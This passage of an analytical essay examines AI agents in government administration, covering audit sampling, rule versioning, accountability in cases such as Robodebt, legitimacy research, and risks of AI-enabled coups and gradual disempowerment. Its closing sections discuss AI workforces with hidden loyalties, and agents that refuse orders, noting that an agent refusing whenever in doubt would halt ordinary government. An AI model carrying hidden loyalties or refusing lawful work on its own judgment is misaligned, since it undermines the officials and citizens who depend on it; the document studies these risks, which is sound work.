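so another 1,000 people a month receive a wrong decision. The office audits 500 random cases every month. On average the auditors used to find

500 × 0.01 = 5 errors, and will now find 500 × 0.02 = 10

but chance moves these numbers up and down. Even at the old rate, an audit finds ten or more errors in about 3% of months. If the office uses ten as its alarm level, it will seldom investigate for nothing. At the new rate, however, the auditors find nine or fewer in about 46% of months. The chance that they miss the rise two months running is

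0.46² ≈ 21%

and by then 2,000 additional people have a wrong decision. All this assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see, which is generous.

With a lower alarm level, the office misses the rise less often but investigates more false alarms. With the alarm at eight errors, it misses the rise in about 22% of months and investigates a false alarm in about 13%. Auditing 2,000 cases instead of 500 and setting the alarm at 30 reduces these to about 4% and 2%, but takes four times the work.

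Choosing the sample more cleverly may be cheaper. Imagine that all the additional errors affect the 5,000 claimants with irregular wages. Their error rate has jumped from 1% to

(50 + 1,000) ÷ 5,000 = 21%

but a random audit of 500 includes only about 25 of them. A separate audit of 100 such claims would find about 21 errors where it used to find one, and nobody could mistake that for chance. The office can look for such groups in its appeals and in the decision records.

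### Fixed code or a written constitution

How easily an office can change a rule also depends on the rule's form. Nathan Schneider describes changing his mind about this in *Constitutional agents for online governance*. He studies online communities, where whoever runs the server usually holds the power. He used to argue that such communities need a base of deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. Members would add modules to it, such as a referendum that can remove an administrator.

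He still sees merit in that plan, because users can trust rigid software to follow its rules whoever benefits. But he found it difficult to build. People also exploited clear rules against their spirit, and those with technical skills regained power because the modules were complicated. He now thinks it may be more plausible for each community to write a constitution in ordinary language and let an AI agent with administrator powers carry it out. Two developments influenced him. Anthropic guides its Claude models with an essay of nearly 30,000 words, and people have begun to let agents run their computers on plain-language instructions, which has caused some chaos.

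Schneider says he reached this conclusion reluctantly. He worries about biases in the models and would keep some fixed checks, such as a supermajority vote that overrides the agent. Unlike a benefits office's claimants, dissatisfied members of his communities can leave. If an agent reads "hardship" generously on Monday and strictly on Tuesday, two claimants with the same facts get different results. The income calculation in the cleaner's case therefore belongs in fixed code, which is also easy to audit. An agent is more useful for reading the letter in which she explains her lost hours, because a program could use that evidence only if its designers had foreseen it.

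No written rule settles every case in advance, so people rely on courts and similar institutions to interpret it. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that these institutions sustain a legal order only if their judgments are clear, general, neutral and stable enough for others to predict and act on. On this view, training an agent to obey a constitution is not enough, because the agent also has to know how the community currently interprets it.

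Hadfield and her colleagues propose public bodies for this purpose, with members chosen by democratic procedures, much as the law governs jury selection. Such a body would maintain a written specification, publish examples of right and wrong behaviour, and answer agents' questions while they work. An agent unsure whether one bad month counts as hardship could ask, and all the other agents would then follow the same answer. If 1% of 100,000 monthly decisions raised a new question, the body would face 1,000 questions a month. The proposal therefore allows for software that predicts the body's rulings, with regular checks against real ones. The proposal is still a research agenda, and the predictions would bring back some of the unpredictability that the body is supposed to remove.

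### When rules change too often

Rapid adaptation can make an office less transparent. If the hardship threshold changes every week, the cleaner cannot tell whether she will still qualify after accepting another shift. She has six weeks to object to a refusal, and by the deadline the office will have changed the threshold six times. The official who hears her objection may struggle to find out which threshold applied.

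Frequent changes also make it harder to learn from mistakes. If a new version is released each week, the monthly audit of 500 cases covers about 125 per version. The auditors would expect to find 1.25 errors from a version with a 1% error rate and 2.5 from one with a 2% rate. That difference is far too small to identify a bad version.

Dated versions solve part of this. The office gives each version of a rule a start and an end date, keeps the old versions public, and decides each case under the version in force on a fixed day, such as the day of the claim. It then names that version in the decision record, as it does in the cleaner's case.

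The office should announce policy changes in advance and put them into effect on a few set dates a year, so that people can prepare and auditors can collect enough cases. It should be able to correct errors that harm claimants immediately and publish those corrections the same day. Officials might be tempted to describe an unpopular policy change as a correction, so someone outside the service should review the list of corrections.

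Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. The office has to keep that version ready, including its language model, which may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model. Rollback also leaves in place the decisions made under the faulty version. The office has to find and reopen all of them without waiting for objections, because a claimant may already have fallen behind with her rent.

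## Accountability, legitimacy and democratic control compared

An office that has made thousands of faulty decisions may not want to reopen them, so it matters who must answer for them and who can make the office stop. The cases differ on both points.

| Case | Work given to software | Who answers in law | Who could stop it | Legitimacy claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Calculating debts | The Australian government | Ministers, and courts once somebody sued | Output: savings |
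| Dutch childcare benefit | Choosing claims to check | The tax authority | Ministers and parliament | Output: less fraud |
| Estonia's planned mandates | Filing applications for people | The person or company behind the agent | That person or company, by withdrawing permission | Output and throughput: easier services, traceable permissions |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to half of federal services | The ministry that runs the service | The prime minister and Cabinet | Output: speed and satisfaction |
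| Albania's Diella | Certificates now, tenders later | The official or body with the legal power | The prime minister | Throughput: tenders without favouritism |
| US federal rules | Choosing rules to repeal, drafting, sorting comments | The agency | The agency's head, the president, Congress and the courts | Output: faster rulemaking |
| Agent-run shops | Prices, orders and some hiring | The company | The company | None, since customers can shop elsewhere |
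| Bowling Green | Sorting residents' ideas | The county's leaders, who need not respond | The county | Input: more residents heard |
| Laws on human review | Preparing decisions for an official | The authority | The reviewer in one case, managers in all | Throughput: a person checks |

In these cases, only people and organisations are legally accountable, whatever titles they give their software. Most of the projects were defended on the grounds of output legitimacy, meaning the quality of their results. Yet Robodebt and the Dutch affair lasted as long as they did largely because of the process, as officials withheld explanations and legal advice from people who needed them.

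The power to stop a system often lay with someone who had a reason to keep it running. Australian ministers had counted on the savings, Albania's prime minister controls the agency that runs Diella, and the UAE judges its ministers on how fast they adopt agents. Claimants could at best win their own cases, and users in Estonia could stop their own agents but not the office's.

### How responsibility spreads

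The cleaner with two part-time jobs lost her housing benefit because one agent passed on an estimated wage without marking it as an estimate. The minister, the head of the agency, the supplier and the reviewer could each have a partly true excuse. Suppose the minister demanded decisions within a week but never saw the system's design. The head of the agency bought the system and allowed one minute for each review, relying on the supplier's tests. The supplier delivered what the contract specified, and the contract did not mention files with missing payslips. The reviewer, A. Berg, signed after 55 seconds because another file was waiting.

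In 2016 Arkansas's human services department stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, and used an algorithm instead. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, the algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In federal court, officials admitted that they had missed the errors the residents' lawyers found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them. The department and its suppliers blamed each other.

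The law usually holds the public body liable. Albania's Constitutional Court took this position on Diella. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the free-market Reason Foundation, argues that American agencies should answer for their suppliers' use of AI as well as their own. Holding the public body liable helps claimants, who can sue one office without having to find out which company wrote the faulty step.

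It does less to change anyone's behaviour. Say the dropped label causes 1,000 wrong refusals that cost claimants €2,000 each, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at €100,000. The supplier then pays

€100,000 ÷ (1,000 × €2,000) = 5%

of the damage and taxpayers cover the rest. The minister and the head of the agency pay nothing. Robodebt's compensation likewise comes from public money.

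It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for what they could have changed. The supplier should answer for the lost label through the contract. The head of the agency should explain the one-minute reviews to the audit office, and the minister should defend the one-week target in parliament. Berg should answer only if there was time to open the payslips. Nobody has a mistake to hide before the system starts, so the office can write most of this down then.

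### An argument that design can keep responsibility with people

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not leave gaps in responsibility. In their account, a democracy can let unelected officials make decisions because those officials answer to superiors, who answer to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. This chain of accountability holds because the people in it care about penalties such as losing a job, a promotion or their liberty.

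An AI system cannot be part of that chain. Developers can train it to respond to rewards, but an operator can remove that response or erase its memory. Deleting a faulty agent protects the next claimant but punishes nobody. If people treat the agent as responsible anyway, those who chose, built and ran it escape blame. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement that allows this an "ethics sink".

One might think that ethics sinks are unavoidable because nobody fully understands how a large model works. Schmitz and Bryson reply that the inner workings of human officials are opaque too, and organisations have long supervised them without understanding every detail. An official can check whether an agent has correctly marked the points on which two documents disagree without knowing anything about the model. They conclude that ethics sinks result from the way organisations design and buy their systems,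 and propose three rules:

1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with people.
2. Make sure people can verify that the system works correctly.
3. Introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor stewardship, the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

The word "just" in the first rule means that Berg cannot be made the scapegoat, because whoever answers for a decision must have been able to decide otherwise. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine they could not really control a "moral crumple zone".

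The framework fits some of the cases well. A prime minister who presents a software minister as incorruptible encourages people to look for responsibility in the wrong place, and so does a shop agent that claims a business's failure as its own. People chose both presentations and could drop them.

Robodebt is harder to fit to Schmitz and Bryson's rules. The fault was easy to verify and the lines of responsibility led clearly to ministers, but officials misled the ombudsman about what they knew. An office could follow the first two rules and still hide a legal opinion, yet Schmitz and Bryson mention courts and freedom of information only in passing.

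Verification also takes more time than the example suggests. The official has to read both documents to find a disagreement that the agent missed, so an office with one minute per case breaks the second rule even if its system is verifiable in principle. In the UAE, the chain of responsibility ends with hereditary rulers, so following all three rules would make ministers answer for their agents but would not create democratic legitimacy.

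Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, take nearly the opposite view. They would treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, though not as persons. They argue that AI now has large-scale effects that no single person directs, and that laws written for products or platforms miss this. The argument has some force when forty offices use the same model and it misreads irregular wages in all of them, because no single office's chain of command covers the whole problem. But the comparison with enterprises is weak on accountability. A court can seize a company's assets or disqualify its directors, whereas an AI system has neither, so a refused claimant is better off with a chain of command that leads to people.

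### What entitles an office to decide

A person can be accountable for every decision they make without having had the right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that being a far better investor than your friend, and sincerely caring about her, does not entitle you to manage her money. They therefore separate the question of who may hold a power from how and for what ends the holder should use it. On their account, only the first question concerns legitimacy.

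Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies' expertise justifies giving them powers that the Constitution assigns to Congress, and that agencies lose this expertise through automation. If officials can't explain their software, Congress might as well hire the software company itself. Calo and Citron would keep both agencies and automation, but they want agencies to adopt tools that increase their expertise, such as the machine learning that a North Carolina police department used to identify officers at risk of misconduct. They admit that their evidence comes from lawsuits, which may show only the worst cases, or only the few that anybody discovered.

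Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise affects how well someone uses a power but cannot give them a right to it. This is a little unfair to Calo and Citron, who discuss agencies that already have a mandate from an elected legislature. In their account, the legislature gave that mandate because of the agencies' expertise, so losing the expertise is a good reason to reconsider the mandate.

The law professor Cary Coglianese is more hopeful about results. He thinks algorithms could make decisions more accurate and, because of their mathematical properties, might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are. A government could earn acceptance by deciding more claims correctly. He worries most that a government run by algorithms would have less empathy, though he adds that existing bureaucracies do not have much.

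The case from results is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If an office decides 2,000 claims a day, officials get 5% wrong and an agent gets 1% wrong, then keeping the officials means

2,000 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 80

more wrong decisions every day. Whoever rejects the agent for the sake of legitimacy has to justify that to the 80 people. But somebody first has to define a wrong decision, and for "hardship" the definition is itself in dispute. The agent's 1% may only mean that it agrees with whoever labelled the test files.

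*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) treats algorithms as institutions because they shape what people can do, much as laws and procedures do. On this view, an AI agent is both an institution and an actor. When it decides what "hardship" means in the cleaner's file, it makes a rule and applies it in the same step, two tasks that a constitution would normally divide between a legislature and an administrative office. The paper proposes that people set and record each agent's objectives and lead the audits, and that many local bodies experiment with different arrangements.

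They also warn against supervising algorithms mainly with more algorithms, since each layer leaves less room for human judgment. This conflicts with proposals such as the automated monitor and penalty system in the simulated market. People cannot read every action of thousands of agents, so without automated monitoring most of those actions would go unseen. People could still choose what the monitor looks for and audit a sample of actions themselves. The local bodies carry a different risk, because authorities with overlapping duties can blame one another, as Arkansas and its suppliers did.

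Another view is that some decisions need a human author. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) describes democratic action as "authored action" taken from within a role. A judge's prison sentence has force because the judge holds an office, has its duties, and answers to the public. Software can produce the same words, but it has none of these relations to an office or the public. Many people would find this argument convincing for decisions to condemn a person or take a child from a family, even if the software made fewer mistakes than a human.

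It is much less convincing for a pension certificate or a routine student grant, where one could call the legislature the author of the decision. A signature does not prove authorship either. If Berg approves a refusal without reading the file, the signed decision has no author, and a letter stating that an agent decided might serve the cleaner better.

Stone and Mittelstadt look for a basis for legitimacy in consent, public reason or democratic authorisation. Consent fails for housing benefit because only the office pays it, so the cleaner cannot refuse the office's software and apply elsewhere. Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires justifications that no reasonable citizen would reject. It works for basic rights but cannot settle how many wrong refusals are tolerable to prevent one wrong payment. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic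 authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and over what. This is meant to ensure that nobody is ruled without having had an equal say, but it does not promise better outcomes.

This seems the most useful test for the cases because it applies only to new power. Parliament authorised the office to apply the income limit, and that authority continues when a computer does the calculation. Nobody authorised a supplier to decide what counts as hardship by how it trained its model, so parliament or an authorised minister would at least have to adopt that choice publicly.

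### Whether people accept decisions made with AI

The most informative recent experiment on perceived legitimacy, in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read one short description of tax administration, one of welfare and one of bail decisions. Each description was randomly assigned to show officials doing the work, AI doing it with stated benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits and one risk. The risks were that government could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not effectively contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

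Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government by half a point, a modest effect of about 0.36 standard deviations, but also increased the feeling of losing control by 0.25 standard deviations. Reading about any one of the risks lowered trust below the level for human officials and increased this feeling by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

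This fits the study's prediction that early acceptance may not last. However, no group read a matching warning about human officials, who can also be slow, opaque and hard to challenge, so part of the effect may come from reading any warning at all.

*How government uses of artificial intelligence affect the perceived warmth and competence* (König and Arnesen, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,569 people in Norway. Participants thought public servants who used AI were less warm and less competent, and both judgments made the decisions less acceptable to them. The effect was stronger for officials who deal directly with citizens. This is a problem for laws that rely on a human reviewer to reassure people, because people may think less of the reviewer too.

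The legitimacy of a decision seems to depend a good deal on whether AI makes it or only helps. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but objected less when AI supported human decision-makers. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a purely supporting role with 181 participants. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display showed these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All participants were then shown decisions that went against their preferences. Using the display made them see the decisions as more legitimate and increased their trust and their understanding of others. The sample is small, but the study tested acceptance among people who disagreed with the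 decisions, where it is hardest to win.

Personal experience with AI may change political attitudes less than expected. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which workers got their tasks from a human manager or an algorithm. The algorithm affected their job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later their views on AI in policing, welfare or education had not changed. Expert information did change those views. A government therefore cannot assume that people who get used to Mira or Diella will come to support AI in decisions about their rights.

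None of these results shows whether a system deserves acceptance. If a real system had the benefits described in the British experiment but people could not contest its decisions, those told only about the benefits would trust it more, but their trust would depend on not knowing about the fault. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, that software can look objective when it isn't, and that companies keep many systems secret. In a survey, Robodebt recipients who agreed to repay a false debt would have appeared to accept the decision.

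Perceived legitimacy still has practical value. A government that needs people to use its services has to respond when they lose confidence, so protests and bad survey results can force changes that no court has ordered.

### Officials as a check on rulers

A ruler who wants to do something unlawful needs other people to carry it out. Police officers have to make the arrests, clerks have to alter the registers, and any of them might refuse, delay, resign or call a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A workforce of agents could be loyal only to the head of an institution. Someone might also build hidden loyalties into a system, or a few people might keep the most capable models to themselves.

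Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the concern to governments that stop short of a coup. It concentrates on the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where checks are already weak. Legislatures often cannot see what these bodies do. AI companies cannot easily police these bodies either, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

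The variety among officials also matters. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another. Imagine an unlawful order to strike opposition voters from the electoral register. It needs the work of 100 clerks, and each has only a 3% chance of refusing or leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

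1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If 100 clerks each have a 3% chance of refusing an order and decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 95%. If 100 copies of one model do the work and all react alike, the chance stays at 3%. Real clerks influence one another, so 95% is too high. A single refusal may not stop the order, but a single leak can alert a court or a newspaper.

One objection is that officials often obey. Most of those who worked on Robodebt did, and the few who protested had no effect at first. Officials may also obstruct lawful policies they dislike, which reduces voters' control. Schmitz and Bryson concede that a strong bureaucracy can help a new government with harmful aims achieve them quickly.

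Still, an unreliable check can be useful. Sandra Palmen's memo about the Dutch parents did not change her superiors' minds in 2017, but parliament had it three years later. An agent that only applied the policy would not have written one. The argument is also much stronger for police and soldiers than for a licensing office, where an unlawful order could do less damage and a disappointed applicant would probably notice it.

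### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Davidson and colleagues worry about people who seize power deliberately. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anybody planning it. States and companies serve people partly because of votes, laws and customers' choices, and partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. A government that treats its workers badly may face strikes, emigration and falling revenue.

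As AI takes over more of the work, it becomes easier to ignore people. Each step can look sensible on its own, as when an office replaces clerks to cut waiting times. Governments would then get more of their revenue from companies that own AI systems and less from wages, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People with less economic power would find it harder to resist the next step. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

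The argument has an important gap. Pensioners and people with severe disabilities do little paid work, yet democracies give them votes and, often, generous support, so people can clearly have rights without being economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among millions of workers who expect to become pensioners, and that nobody has tried a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed. The evidence cannot settle this yet, because agents still fail at many ordinary tasks and none of the cases comes close to making most people's work unnecessary.

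The opposite trend is also possible. Caputo hopes that AI will help ordinary people understand and challenge complicated rules, which would give them more influence even if the state needed less of their labour. Much depends on whether citizens get tools as good as the government's. Most residents of the UAE cannot vote, and their willingness to come and work is one of the few forms of influence they have, so the UAE would be an early place to see whether services get worse for people as their work becomes less necessary.

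### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design agents to comply with a broad set of laws even when the person in charge orders otherwise, much as a clerk can refuse an illegal order. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys that person but is willing to break the law. The law could impose duties on an agent without giving it rights or treating it as a person. Requiring such law-following agents would be particularly important in government, because governments hold powers that nobody else has.

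In Robodebt, such an agent could have declined to issue a debt notice based on averaged income, stated which legal requirement was not met, and referred the case to a person outside the chain of command. It could have raised the same objection 20,000 times a week, with no career at risk.

Law-following agents protect people against illegal acts but not against injustice that the law permits. In the Dutch affair, an agent that followed the law as the courts then read it would have enforced the all-or-nothing rule, while some human officials might have hesitated. A ruler with a majority in parliament can also change the law to make an order legal before giving it.

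It can also be hard to tell whether an order is unlawful. Robodebt's officials eventually had legal opinions on both sides. An agent that refused whenever it had doubts would halt ordinary government, and whoever trained it would gain a veto over elected ministers. One possible answer is for the agent to refuse only clear violations, such as striking voters off a register without legal grounds, and to record doubtful orders and send them to a court or legal adviser. Forged documents would remain a problem, as they were in the newsroom shop, because an agent can only follow the law if it knows who has authority to give an order.

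Giving an agent legal duties is also in tension with Schmitz and Bryson's position that software cannot bear responsibility. The two proposals are compatible if the agent's duty is treated as a design requirement and people answer for breaches. An official who gave an unlawful order would remain liable, and so would a supplier who had promised that the agent would refuse such an order if the agent carried it out. Otherwise, they could excuse themselves by saying that the agent had judged the order lawful.

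The refusal offers little protection if the government can remove it. A minister who cannot persuade 100 clerks may be able to have one technician change the agents' instructions overnight. Schmitz and Bryson suggest testing in advance whether a hostile new government could quickly turn a system against the constitution. An office could make this harder by requiring a court or a cross-party committee to approve any change to the agents' legal limits, and by keeping enough trained officials to run essential services if the agents have to be switched off.
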